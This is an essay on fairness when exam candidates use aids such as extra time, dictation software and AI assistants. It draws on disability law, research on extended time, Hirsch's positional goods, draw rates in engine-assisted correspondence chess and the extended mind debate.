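Disability law in the UK and the US mostly avoids guessing how well someone would have done without a disability. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, exam boards must take reasonable steps if their arrangements put a disabled candidate at a substantial disadvantage compared with candidates who are not disabled. They do not have to change a "competence standard", meaning a standard for deciding whether someone has a particular level of ability, but they may have to change how they assess it. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons explains this distinction in *Reasonable adjustments for students and the UK disability discrimination legislation*. For example, a vet school could require students to know how to diagnose a lame horse, but might have to let a disabled student type the answer.

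The High Court considered this distinction in 2024, in *University Of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart*. Natasha Abrahart was a physics student with severe social anxiety, and her course required her to discuss her laboratory work in interviews. She took her own life, and her father sued the university. Cedrec's *University appeal against Equality Act finding dismissed* reports that the university argued the oral assessments were a competence standard, which it had no duty to adjust. The university lost. It needed to know whether she understood her experiments, but could have found out by other means, such as written questions.

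Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act similarly require the results of admission and licensing exams to reflect what the exam is meant to measure, not a candidate's impaired sight, hearing, speech or manual skills, unless those are the skills being tested. An exam body can refuse an aid that would fundamentally alter what the exam measures. The same limit applied in Casey Martin's golf case.

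The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled people who can perform the essential functions of a job with them, unless this would cause undue hardship. Employers need not remove an essential function or accept less work. A dyslexic surveyor therefore has a better case for software that proofreads reports than a dyslexic proofreader does.

UK employers must also make reasonable adjustments, including to their recruitment tests. The Government Legal Service required an applicant with Asperger's syndrome to take a multiple-choice test of judgement and refused her request to give short written answers instead. In 2017 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that the refusal was discriminatory. The ruling helps applicants who want to show their judgement in another format, but it would be much less help to an applicant who wanted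 an AI assistant to exercise that judgement.

The law is easier to apply than the Leeper test because nobody has to estimate what a candidate would have achieved without the disability. But it is less precise, since a lawful adjustment might leave one candidate well short of that level and take another past it.

### Which AI tools exam boards accept

UK exam boards already accept a lot of software that does part of a candidate's work. Under JCQ's rules, a candidate whose disability entitles them to a scribe can dictate to speech recognition software instead, even if the software has predictive text. The candidate loses the marks for spelling, punctuation and grammar unless they dictate those as well. Candidates can't use this arrangement in modern foreign language exams.

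In the reading section of an English language exam, a human may not read the text aloud to the candidate, but a computer may if the software "does not decode or interpret the paper". JCQ reasons that a candidate with a computer reader is still working independently. It also argues that a human reader would turn a foreign language reading paper into a listening test, though a computer voice would seem to do the same. A better argument for the distinction is that a human might give hints, for instance by stressing the important word in a question.

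Generative assistants are treated differently. A JCQ leaflet for candidates bans AI tools from exams and calls using them there a form of cheating. So the invented candidate could dictate if she qualified for a scribe, but she could not use the assistant. The Leeper test led to the same two answers, but the boards reach them by looking at what the software does, without calculating anyone's advantage.

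JCQ's earlier guidance for 2025/26 also encouraged schools to think about candidates' future jobs. It said that extra time might not be the best arrangement and suggested alternatives, including assistive technology, that would prepare candidates for the workplace. JCQ (2026) removed the references to the workplace in March. It also planned to skip its usual September edition of the rules while it reviewed how it consults schools, according to The Dyslexia Shop's *JCQ AARA March 2026 Update* (2026). The guidance therefore no longer supports one of the better arguments for letting disabled candidates use an AI assistant now, which is that they will use one at work. The remaining purpose, removing barriers to the exam, supports a much narrower set of tools.

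Morgan (2026), in *Reasonable adjustments for neurodivergent students in higher education*, argues for going further and allowing regulated use of a language model as a reasonable adjustment for a student who has trouble with written expression but not with reasoning. The argument follows naturally from the distinction between a standard and the method of assessing it. If a history essay is meant to test reasoning, for example, prose is only the method of assessment.

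In practice, it is hard to separate help with writing from help with reasoning. An assistant that turns a student's spoken notes into paragraphs may also supply a missing step in the argument, and the examiner will see only the finished essay. The proposal is therefore more convincing if the university can limit what the assistant does or compare the essay with the student's notes.

### Does extra time help everyone?

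Extra time is a much older aid than AI, and researchers have studied whether it gives disabled candidates an advantage. It is also very common. Between 16.6% and 25.5% of the students assessed had 25% extra time, according to Ofqual's *Understanding and improving access arrangements* (2025).

The usual defence of extra time is the "maximum potential thesis", according to which candidates without disabilities already do their best within the normal limit, so extra time should help only those whose disability slows them down. If this is right, extra time removes a barrier without giving anyone an advantage.

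*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual. Most of the studies compared scores under standard and extended time, often for groups with and without learning disabilities. Thirty-two of the studies were American, and 27 covered only English or maths. Many gave candidates 50% or 100% more time, so they are an imperfect guide to the English practice of giving 25%.

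The thesis holds only in some of these studies. In one reading test from 1991, extra time helped students with learning disabilities but not the others. More often both groups gained, and the disabled students gained more. But in several experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Lewandowski and colleagues, students without disabilities gained more. The researchers had deliberately set time limits so tight that nobody had enough time, even with the extension. A few studies found no significant gain for any group, apparently because most candidates had finished within the standard time.

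The effects also varied within groups. In one study that found no significant overall benefit, the effects on individual students with learning disabilities ranged from "large negative" to "large positive". Cuff and colleagues suggest that some candidates use the extra minutes to change right answers to wrong ones. Others may benefit from feeling less anxious, even if they never use the time. A study of test logs, *Causal Mediation and Functional Outcome Analysis with Process Data*, found that having extra time had a significantly greater psychological effect on how students with disabilities got through the questions than on how other students did. Given this variation, an average effect size would be a poor guide to any particular exam.

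For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the evidence is weaker still. One study in the review found that students with more symptoms benefited less from extra time. But *Efficacy of Extended Time on Exams for College Students and Applicants*, the protocol for a randomised trial, notes that none of the study's participants were recruited as having ADHD, and that they did a ten-minute reading task with five extra minutes. The trial will compare students with and without ADHD, testing each student under both standard and extended time limits.

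One could also check whether scores earned with extra time predict later performance as well as scores earned without it. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* discusses an American study that did this for the medical school admission test. The 449 students who had taken it with extra time later passed their licensing exams at lower rates than the 76,262 who had taken it under standard conditions. This might mean that extra time had inflated their admission scores. But the researchers didn't know which students also had extra time in the licensing exams, and not having it could have lowered their pass rate.

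Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from how tight the time limits were. Suppose an exam takes most candidates 60 minutes, a slightly slow reader 66 and a very slow reader 75, and both slow readers get 25% extra time. If the standard limit is 50 minutes, most candidates get through 83% of the exam. The slow readers each have 62.5 minutes, which fairly brings the very slow reader to the same 83% but gives the slightly slow reader an unfair advantage, at 95%. If the board raises the standard limit to 60 minutes, everyone can finish and the unfair advantage largely disappears.

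This matters because nobody knows how much extra time each candidate needs. Cuff and colleagues found no empirical basis for allowing 25% extra time, although one study found that, on a particular reading test, it would have let students with learning disabilities attempt as many questions as other students. Giving everybody a generous time limit makes errors in deciding who needs how much extra time much less harmful, except in exams meant to measure speed.

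Extra time is little use to candidates who don't know the answer, so its benefit stops once they have written down what they know. AI assistants have no equivalent of a generous time limit, because they can supply the answer. The research on extra time therefore offers some reassurance about dictation and text-to-speech software, but hardly any about generative AI.

### Is a "normal" baseline fair?

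Exam boards and the Leeper panel use different ideas of what is normal. The panel compared Leeper with how he would have been without his disability, while JCQ compares candidates with the general population. JCQ describes a 16-year-old who scores 125 on underlying ability and 94 to 96 on cognitive processing, on a scale where the average is usually 100. He gets no extra time because he has no history of needing it and his processing scores are average for the population, though far below his own ability. Under the panel's approach, he could at least have argued that something was holding him back.

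Some critics think any such baseline is arbitrary. Richard, Issanchou and Ferez (2020), in *Fairness, Regulation of Technology and Enhanced Human*, argue that the line between natural and artificial performance is a social choice that sports authorities treat as a fact of nature. They contrast Pistorius's case with the Cybathlon, a Swiss competition first held in 2016, where disabled people race with powered limbs, wheelchairs and exoskeletons. Its organisers wrote the rules around the technology instead of trying to subtract its effects.

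The same objection applies to exams. Suppose two candidates would each score 52 by hand and 61 with dictation. Neither chose to write slowly, but only one may dictate, because she has a diagnosis of dyslexia and the other writes slightly too fast to qualify for help. The Leeper test would also cap the dyslexic candidate's score at the 64 she would have got without dyslexia, although nobody caps the score of a candidate with an exceptional memory.

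The reply is that an exam has to leave some inequalities uncorrected, because they are what it measures. If a board compensated candidates for every disadvantage, including a poor grasp of history, all of them would get the same mark. The philosopher Norman Daniels made a related argument about health care, that disease and disability deprive people of opportunities their talents would otherwise have given them, and that treatment restores a fair share of those opportunities. On this view, the baseline protects people's chance to use their talents but does not require equal talents.

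This is a good reason to have a baseline for the abilities that an exam measures, but not for other abilities. If handwriting speed isn't part of what a history exam measures, the board could let both candidates dictate without deciding which of them is disabled. JCQ already does something like this with reading pens, which scan a word and speak it aloud. Schools can provide them without an application or evidence of need, as long as the pens have no built-in dictionary. Eligibility rules are still necessary where help is expensive, as with human scribes, or where it does more than remove a barrier. A generative assistant does more than remove a barrier, so a board cannot avoid deciding who qualifies by letting everyone use one.

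## Is an advantage still unfair if everyone can have it?

If an exam board gave every candidate the same AI assistant, it would settle the complaints about broken rules and unequal access. Even if the marks were still valid, critics could still object that an aid people want only to get ahead of each other helps nobody once everyone has it.

### Standing on tiptoe

The economist Fred Hirsch wrote in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". He wanted to explain why economic growth so often disappoints people. Better technology can produce more food and cars, but not more paintings by Rembrandt, unspoilt beaches or top jobs.

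Hirsch used the term "positional goods" without defining it neatly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his definition as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Who gets them depends on how people rank on something else, such as income or, for jobs, qualifications. As more people compete for the same top jobs, getting one takes more education than it once did.

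Philosophers mostly use a different definition, from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's paper "Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods" (2006). Under this definition, a good is positional if its absolute value to its holders depends on how much of it they have compared with others. A top job is positional in Hirsch's sense because there are few such jobs, while the degree someone uses to get it is positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense because it is worth less when rivals have better degrees.

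Applied to aids in exams, the argument goes like this:

1. An exam gives a fixed number of places to the candidates who rank highest.
2. The only thing an aid does for its user is improve their rank.
3. If everyone uses the aid, the ranks stay as they were.
4. So when everyone uses it, nobody benefits.
5. The aid costs money, time or health.
6. So when everyone uses it, everyone is worse off by what it costs.

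If 1,000 candidates compete for 100 places and each spends £200 on the aid, they spend £200,000 in total and the same 100 people get in. Each candidate still has a reason to pay, because anyone who refused would fall behind.

Hirsch called such contests zero-sum, meaning that the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, prefers "win-lose", because their defining feature is that one side can gain only at another's expense, whether or not the gains and losses cancel out. They don't cancel out here, because the aid costs £200,000.

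The argument shows that universal use would be wasteful, not that it would be unfair, and could justify a ban even if every candidate had the same aid.

### Is education only a competition?

In *Enhancement and Cheating*, Roache (2008) rejects the second premise. The article is about drugs such as modafinil and Ritalin, and assumes they are safe, non-addictive and available to everyone. Roache agrees that society should discourage a drug if it only helps people beat each other. But a drug that keeps surgeons and pilots alert also protects patients and passengers, and one that helped scientists cure cancer sooner could save millions of lives. Students might use such drugs to understand more of the world as well as to get better grades.

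A supporter of a ban could insist that education is only a competition for qualifications. Roache replies that qualifications would then be purely positional too, so the same argument would be a reason to ban them.

This last step considers only the candidates' interests. Suppose a medical degree did nothing for its holders except get them a job. Patients would still benefit if the jobs went to the people who would make the best doctors, so the exam would be worth holding. An aid that left the order of the candidates unchanged would not help patients. One could therefore consistently keep the exam and ban the aid.

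Roache is right that most aids do more than improve people's ranks, but the other benefits come mainly from using the aids to work or study. A law student who uses an AI assistant to understand contracts while revising learns something, but using it in the exam would gain her little besides marks. An exam board could therefore ban assistants from the exam hall with hardly any loss of the benefits Roache describes. A similar ban on drugs would be harder, since a urine test on the day of the exam might also catch students who had taken them only to revise.

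Roache also asks why schools should treat a drug differently from coffee or a private tutor, which they allow. When Roache made the same case on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, a commenter replied that people who take the drugs only for exams mislead employers about how well they will perform from day to day. Roache answered that cramming does this too, and that the sensible solution is to change how we assess students. That may be the best solution in the long run, but the fact that exam results are already somewhat misleading is no reason to make them more so.

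### Can everyone gain at once?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that enhancement "need not be primarily a zero sum affair", because the enhancements most likely to spread are those that make people more productive. In an interview excerpt in The Dish's *Enhancing The World* (2012), he gives computers and literacy as examples. The only literate person in the world would have some advantages, but a much poorer life than a reader has now, when billions of others can read and write. Literacy is in this respect the opposite of a positional good, because it becomes more valuable as more people have it. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* adds that enhancement could improve political life by making people better citizens.

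Hirsch could accept all this and still expect the competition to get worse. AI could make a whole country richer without creating more beaches or more chief executive jobs. Hirsch thought that once people's basic wants are satisfied, they turn to these scarce things.

The supply of good jobs may not be fixed in the way the supply of beaches is. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, argues that more education can improve the job prospects of the least educated even if they remain the least educated, because the number of jobs is not fixed. Whether that is true probably depends on the job. Employers in a growing economy can create more well-paid posts, but Korea sets its shrinking quota for certified public accountants in advance, so greater skill among the candidates would not add places.

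Roache and Buchanan both show that few aids are purely positional. Brighouse and Swift accept that some goods have both kinds of value, as Harry Brighouse (2004), in *More on Positional Goods*, says in summarising their paper. What matters is how much of an aid's value is positional, which can be put into a simple formula. Let *B* be what the aid is worth to one user while everyone else's behaviour stays the same, *p* the share of that value that comes from rank, and *c* the cost. If everyone uses the aid, the gains in rank cancel out, so it is worth having only if:

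*(1 − p) × B > c*

Suppose the aid costs £150 and is worth £500 to someone who has it when others don't. If 60% of that value is positional, each person keeps £200 of benefit when everyone has the aid, and is £50 better off after paying for it. If 80% is positional, each keeps only £100 and is £50 worse off. The break-even point is 70%. Benefits to other people, such as the productivity gains Buchanan describes, would raise the break-even point.

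Nobody has measured *p* for AI assistants, and it must vary a lot between uses. It is probably low for someone learning to program and close to 100% for someone sitting a competitive exam. But many assistants cost little or nothing, so by this formula even one whose benefit is mostly positional could be worth having. Any good argument against giving them to every candidate has to rest on more than their price.

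### Do the ranks really stay the same?

The third premise is that ranks stay the same if everyone uses the aid. This is true of some aids but not others, as two tables of invented figures show. Four candidates take an exam marked out of 100. "Alone" is the mark each would get on average without help, and "luck" is measurement error, such as a generous marker or a question that the candidate happened to revise.

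In the first table, the aid adds ten marks to everyone's average:

| Candidate | Alone | With the aid | Luck | Final mark | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 80 | 90 | −2 | 88 | 1 |
| Beth | 70 | 80 | +1 | 81 | 2 |
| Chen | 60 | 70 | −1 | 69 | 3 |
| Dora | 50 | 60 | +4 | 64 | 4 |

The aid doesn't change the order, so if there are two places, Amir and Beth get them. Any money spent on the aid is wasted, as Hirsch would have predicted.

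In the second table, the aid recovers nine out of every ten marks that a candidate would have lost, and everyone has the same luck as before:

| Candidate | Alone | With the aid | Luck | Final mark | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 80 | 98 | −2 | 96 | 3 |
| Beth | 70 | 97 | +1 | 98 | 2 |
| Chen | 60 | 96 | −1 | 95 | 4 |
| Dora | 50 | 95 | +4 | 99 | 1 |

Dora, the weakest candidate, now comes first, and Amir misses out. The aid still treats everyone alike, but it has narrowed the spread due to ability to three marks, so a few marks of luck decide the order.

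Luck affects marks less near the top of the scale, since a candidate who gets nearly everything right has little room to be lucky, but the gaps between candidates shrink faster. Suppose the exam has 100 separate one-mark questions. By the standard formula for this kind of test, Amir's mark would typically vary by about 4 either way when his average is 80, and by about 1.4 when it is 98. His lead over Beth falls from ten marks to one. If a tie counts as half a win, he would beat her about 95% of the time without the aid, but only about two-thirds of the time with it.

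An AI assistant's effect is probably closer to the one in the second table, at least on a conventional written exam. The AI glasses tested in Hong Kong did well enough to leave their wearer little room for improvement. Real aids may help some people more than others, which would also change the order.

So the tiptoe argument can understate the harm. In the first table, candidates waste their money but the right people get the places. In the second, the exam is something like a lottery. A lottery is fair to the candidates in one sense, but Amir studied for an exam, and an employer who hires Dora expects the best of the four.

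### What happened to correspondence chess

Correspondence chess shows what can happen to a ranking when everyone is allowed to use a powerful aid. Players send each other moves online and usually have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, programs that play far better than any human, even in its world championship.

In the championship final, everyone plays everyone else once. Players drew 75% of the games in the 25th final, which began in 2009, according to figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The rate reached 93.4% in the 30th, which began in 2017. It was lower in the 32nd, at 87.5%, largely because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. At most four of the 120 games between the other players had a winner.

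The 33rd final ended in August 2025 after almost three years. Of the 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other ten were wins only because A. S. Dronov, a former world champion, died during the tournament. The ten players who had not finished their games against him got those wins and shared the title. The other six had already drawn with him. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, calls the outcome "perhaps paradoxical". By August 2026, players in the 34th final had completed 54% of their games, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

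This is a real example of what the second table shows. All the players had access to strong engines, so access was reasonably equal, but the results no longer showed who was best. The comparison with exams is not exact, since chess may simply be a draw if both sides play well, but two candidates who get everything right are also tied.

Over-the-board chess, where players sit opposite each other and may not use engines, has moved in the same direction but not as far. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Modern players draw more often because they make far fewer mistakes, so draws can be common even when engines are banned. But players still make some mistakes at the board, and they can settle a tied match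 with faster games, in which they make more.

The ICCF could ban engines, though it would have trouble checking what players do at home. Its *Report of the Rules Director* records that the rules committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support.

Organisers have instead tried changing the task. In November 2025 the ICCF was running a trial tournament in which players had to start from set openings. One participant wrote in *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread started by Uski (2025), that he expected 99% of the games to have a winner. Contests between engines already use set openings, and *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) gives a draw rate of only 47% for one such final.

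However, more wins do not necessarily make a better ranking. If an opening strongly favours White, each player may win with White and lose with Black, which separates them no better than two draws would. An exam board that set harder papers for candidates with AI would face a similar problem. The marks would spread out again, but the board would have to check that they reflected something worth measuring.

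### What people object to

Many people seem to have a different concern from Hirsch's. In experiments published in 2021, psychologists asked people about drugs that improve thinking, describing them as legal, accessible and affordable. Participants still objected that using them in competitions was unfair. Those who objected also gave the winner's skill less credit for the win, especially if they cared a lot about fairness.

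A follow-up study described a world in which competitors commonly used such drugs. Objections about fairness disappeared, and participants gave more credit to the winner's skill. Objections based on purity, roughly the feeling that the drugs contaminate the user, remained when the drugs were common and also applied to recreational use.

These results suggest that people distinguish between an aid that everyone *can* have and one that everyone *does* have. This makes some sense, since an affordable drug still puts its users ahead of anyone who chooses not to take it, an advantage that disappears once everyone takes it.

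A less flattering explanation is that people tend to accept whatever is common. Other experiments found that making a medical treatment more accessible made it seem more normal, which weakened the moral distinction people drew between treating illness and enhancing healthy people. If something similar happened in the 2021 study, the participants may have got used to the drugs without finding any good reason to think them fair. We also can't tell from their answers whether the competition could still identify the best competitor. In the second table above, every candidate uses the aid, yet the result is close to arbitrary.

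People may object to enhancement for reasons other than fairness. Faber, Savulescu and Douglas (2016), in *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?*, distinguish the idea that enhancement is unfair to others from the idea that it makes the user's achievement hollow. *Enhancement and desert* reports that Faber and collaborators also found that people thought a success less deserved if the person had taken a cognitive enhancer. Giving everyone the drug would deal with unfairness to rivals, but it's hard to see why it would make an achievement less hollow.

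### Ban it, share it, tax it, or make rank matter less

A ban is the obvious remedy when an aid is almost entirely positional. Some philosophers would call this levelling down, making people more equal by taking something from the better off without giving anything to anyone else. The levelling-down objection is that this cannot be an improvement, since it is better for nobody. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, describes it as a standard objection to theories on which only equality matters in itself. Most egalitarians also value the goods being distributed, so they can admit that levelling down makes things worse in one respect.

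Brighouse and Swift make the more ambitious reply that taking positional goods from those at the top helps those at the bottom, in at least one respect. If your rival loses a degree, yours is worth more in the job market. Anyone who cares about the worst off then has a reason to level down, even if they don't care about equality for its own sake.

Tyssedal thinks this is false in general, and imagines ten candidates competing for three attractive jobs. If the most educated lose some of their education but the candidates' ranking doesn't change, the same three people get the jobs. If all ten end up with the same education, there are still only three jobs, and employers have to choose in some other way, which may or may not help the candidates who used to be at the bottom.

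Freiman adds that levelling down could reduce the number of jobs. In one of his examples, levelling down opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents six others that they could have had from being created, so it harms the people it is supposed to help.

For a ban on AI in exams, the force of the objection depends on who was using it:

- If only some candidates used the assistant, a ban changes the order, and some of the others gain places. Brighouse and Swift's reply works here.
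- If everyone used it and the order was unaffected, a ban saves everyone the cost. Nobody loses anything except the seller.
- If everyone used it and luck decided the order, a ban helps the stronger candidates and everyone who relies on the results.

The objection has much more force against a general ban on students using AI, because a ban would also take away whatever AI helps them learn. Equal provision can also have hidden drawbacks. Freiman's *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education* argues that if a government caps spending on schooling, rich families will help their children in other ways that benefit the poor less.

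Supplying the aid to everyone is the better remedy when most of its value is not positional, as with literacy. It addresses unequal access and spreads the wider benefits Buchanan describes. In a competitive exam, though, it produces one of the outcomes shown in the two tables, either waste or a ranking that depends largely on luck. The aid also has to be supplied again whenever a better version comes out, and Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, warns of a "rat race" in which each generation of users loses out to the next.

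A tax would discourage people from buying aids mainly to get ahead, while still allowing other uses. The economist Robert Frank defends consumption taxes on similar grounds, since people spend a great deal on things whose value depends on how they compare with what others have. In the invented example, the aid is worth £500 to a buyer and costs £150, and the ideal tax would equal the positional part of its value. If 60% of the value is positional, the tax is £300 and the buyer still gains £50. If 80% is positional, the tax is £400 and the buyer would lose £50, so nobody buys the aid.

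A tax on positional advantages works in theory but would be hard to apply to AI. The same subscription can help someone learn French and polish a job application, and a tax collector cannot tell which part of its value is positional. A tax would also deter poorer users first, which would bring back the complaint about unequal access.

The last option is to attach less reward to rank. The Korean tax accountants' exam already does this in years when enough candidates meet the standard, since nobody then has to get in by rank. A profession could go further and drop its quota, or a university could hold a lottery among applicants above a certain mark. Candidates near the threshold would still be tempted to use an aid, but those well above it would gain nothing by scoring higher.

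This remedy reduces the positional share, which the other remedies leave unchanged. But it doesn't ensure that people who pass with an AI assistant can do the job, and it cannot eliminate all scarcity. A hospital with one vacancy for a heart surgeon still has to choose among the candidates who passed, and its patients would not want it to draw lots. Hirsch thought leadership had a similar limit, because sharing a top job among several people takes away much of what made them want it.

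## Whose performance is it when a machine does part of the thinking?

The arguments about rank and cost, and the complaint that a score no longer measures the person, all treat the candidate and the aid as separate. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, because a tool can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it closely enough. If they are right, taking away a candidate's AI assistant before an exam is closer to impairing her mind than to removing an outside aid.

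### Otto's notebook

The parity principle comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. It holds that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it also counts as thinking outside. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her head to see whether it will fit, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. A future player might have a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would clearly be part of her thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently, since only the location has changed.

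In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

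They list four features that make the notebook such a clear case:

1. Otto always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can easily get the information out.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers call the first three conditions crucial but have doubts about the fourth. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of them, unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting. Many students now fit that description. Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, considers building "hybrid thinking systems" basic human nature, and thinks we should remember this as people increasingly work with AI.

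### Into the exam hall

*Thinking Beyond the Brain* (Wheeler, 2011) considers what exams should allow if a tool can be part of its user's mind. Many exam boards allow a standard calculator but not a candidate's own phone. Yet by Wheeler's reasoning, the better a phone fits its owner's habits and preferences, the stronger the case for counting it as part of her mind, and "surely we want to allow that into the examination hall". On this view, an exam without such tools tests only part of the candidate's mind.

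Heersmink and Knight (2018), in *Distributed learning*, agree that exams focus too much on unaided brains. They distinguish tools that support a student until she can manage alone, which they compare to a crutch, from tools that become a lasting part of an ability, which they compare to part of a bridge. Written numerals in long multiplication are an example of the second kind. Examiners could let people use the tools that are part of their abilities, or deliberately remove them, which Heersmink and Knight liken to knocking down the bridge to see how people get across.

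Heersmink and Knight's main example is Denmark, which tried letting high school students use the internet in exams and then extended the policy. They call these exams a promising start. Students could open most websites, except those that let them communicate with each other. In Danish language exams, they might have to interpret and combine political speeches, documentaries and film clips. In mathematics, they could look up formulae and check their results on calculation sites. They still needed enough background knowledge to know what to look for.

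This was a sensible design for the internet of 2018. A website could supply a formula, but the student had to recognise that the problem called for it. An AI assistant can do that too, so an exam board that kept the same rules but allowed assistants would no longer be testing whether students could do this themselves.

### An assistant is not a notebook

Even if a tool is part of a person's mind, that doesn't mean every test must include it. An optician covers one eye at a time, although both belong to the patient. A doctor who wanted to know whether Otto's disease had progressed would test him without his notebook, however central it was to his life. Wheeler accepts that examiners may sometimes want to test "the naked brain", though he thinks they need a good reason. Clark and Chalmers also say that the abilities people carry with them everywhere are of interest in their own right.

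Basing exam rules on the extended mind thesis would be risky in any case. Its main rival is the embedded view, on which Otto's notebook strongly affects his thinking but remains an aid to a mind inside his head. In *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023) agree with earlier critics that no evidence can currently settle which view is right. An exam board cannot wait for an answer, and it doesn't need one to decide what it wants to know about a candidate.

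The extended mind thesis also permits more than most of its supporters would want in an exam. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a person's beliefs could be partly in the mind of a spouse, an accountant or a collaborator. If candidates may bring everything that belongs to their minds into an exam, they may also bring a sufficiently close collaborator. The Danish authorities blocked this kind of help, and an AI assistant is much more like a collaborator than a notebook, since it can answer questions that its user has never thought about.

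Suppose a law school allows AI assistants in a contract law exam. Tom pastes in each question and submits the assistant's answers unchanged. Priya breaks the questions down, makes the assistant argue both sides, notices that it has misread a clause and rewrites its conclusion. Tom gets 70 and Priya gets 85.

Both of them always have the assistant with them and find it easy to use, but only Tom accepts its answers automatically. By the first three conditions, then, the assistant counts more clearly as part of his mind than of hers. Record and Miller raise this problem more generally in *Taking iPhone Seriously*. A responsible driver checks her phone's directions against the road, yet Clark has conceded that if Otto began to double-check his notebook, it would no longer clearly count as part of his mind. Record and Miller conclude that the condition of automatic trust should be dropped. The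 condition is certainly perverse for an examiner, because it gives the most credit for the machine's work to the student who did the least.

The fourth condition would rule out the assistant for both students, since neither had already accepted its answers. Clark and Chalmers may be right that a belief doesn't need this kind of history, but the history matters a great deal in an exam. Otto must have once learned the address to write it down, whereas Tom may never have learned any contract law.

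The law school has practical reasons to find out. A client may ask Tom a question in a meeting where he can't use the assistant, or the assistant may make a mistake that he has to catch. Heersmink and Knight mention a similar argument by the philosopher Neil Levy, that being able to work without calculators and spellcheckers is part of intelligence because those tools are fallible.

### What is left to assess?

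These reasons may weaken as AI improves. Schools often respond to automation by trying to teach skills that machines won't have soon. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo warns that such skills could run out sooner than expected, and imagines a world in which AI has every human skill. People would still need some skills to understand and influence that world. Since they would mostly work with machines, Hernández-Orallo proposes judging individuals, human or machine, by what they contribute to the teams they will work in.

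The simplest way to calculate a person's contribution would be:

*contribution = score of the person and assistant together − score of the assistant alone*

Tom's contribution is zero because he handed in the assistant's work unchanged, while Priya's is 15. This is clearly better than giving Tom a respectable pass for copying.

But the figure depends on the assistant as much as on the person. If next year's version scores 84 alone and Priya gets 86 with it, her contribution falls from 15 to two, although she knows no less law. The AI glasses in the Hong Kong engineering exam scored 92.5%, so nobody could have added more than 7.5 marks. With an assistant that had every human skill, most people would not improve the answers, and some would make them worse by changing correct ones.

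At that point, an exam could no longer detect understanding by looking for better answers. Priya would still have good reason to want to understand her contract. If she can follow the assistant's reasoning, she can judge whether it has pursued what she wants, even if she could not have drafted a better contract herself. An examiner could test her understanding on its own by asking her to explain the contract.

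AI can extend people's thinking to "totally new capabilities", as Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out in *AI Extenders*. Some work will be impossible for any human to do alone, so examiners will only be able to test how well people do it with the machine.

### Does aided success deserve less credit?

Some bioethicists would separately object that, even if the assistant were part of Priya's mind, her success is worth less than if she had worked alone. Leon Kass fears that enhancement separates performance from effort. Michael Sandel thinks that as an athlete relies more on drugs, our admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". John Harris worries about losing the freedom to fail. Carter and Pritchard, in *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, illustrate the worry with a cheat code that removes all the obstacles from a computer game, which makes it hard to see why anyone would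 care about winning.

Carter and Pritchard answer by distinguishing weak achievements from strong ones. Raising your arm is a weak achievement, since you succeed through your own ability but without difficulty. A strong achievement also requires great skill or overcoming a serious obstacle, such as someone holding your arm down. They imagine Moddy, who takes the drug modafinil to stay awake and solves a maths problem that she would otherwise have abandoned. Her success is still a strong achievement, because she did the mathematics herself and someone without her skill would have failed even with the drug.

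This reply helps Priya more than Tom. She used her knowledge of law to find the misread clause, and the assistant left her some difficult work. Tom is more like the visitor in another of Carter and Pritchard's examples, who asks a passer-by the way to a landmark. The visitor may come to know the way, but mostly because of the passer-by's ability.

Priya's case differs somewhat from Moddy's, though, because the assistant can get 70 in the exam by itself, while modafinil can't solve a maths problem. Her skill explains the other 15 marks. Whether she also deserves credit for the first 70 depends on whether she could have earned them without the assistant, which her exam paper can't show.

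Carter and Pritchard's second reply draws on the extended mind. If a device is properly integrated with its user, through feedback loops in which each keeps affecting the other, then the device's work counts as the user's own and the user gets the credit. This test favours Priya, who went back and forth with the assistant, over Tom, who asked once and copied. The test of automatic trust favoured Tom. According to Record and Miller, a similar test based on continuous two-way interaction would also seem to exclude Otto's notebook, so supporters of the extended mind thesis cannot simply replace automatic trust with interaction.

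Priya may not need this second reply. Cassinadri and Fasoli discuss an argument that assessors should treat a disabled student's assistive tools as part of her mind, or they will give her too little credit. They object that people can also earn credit for using a tool well, including for judging when and how to use it. Priya can earn this credit even if the assistant is no more a part of her than a library is.

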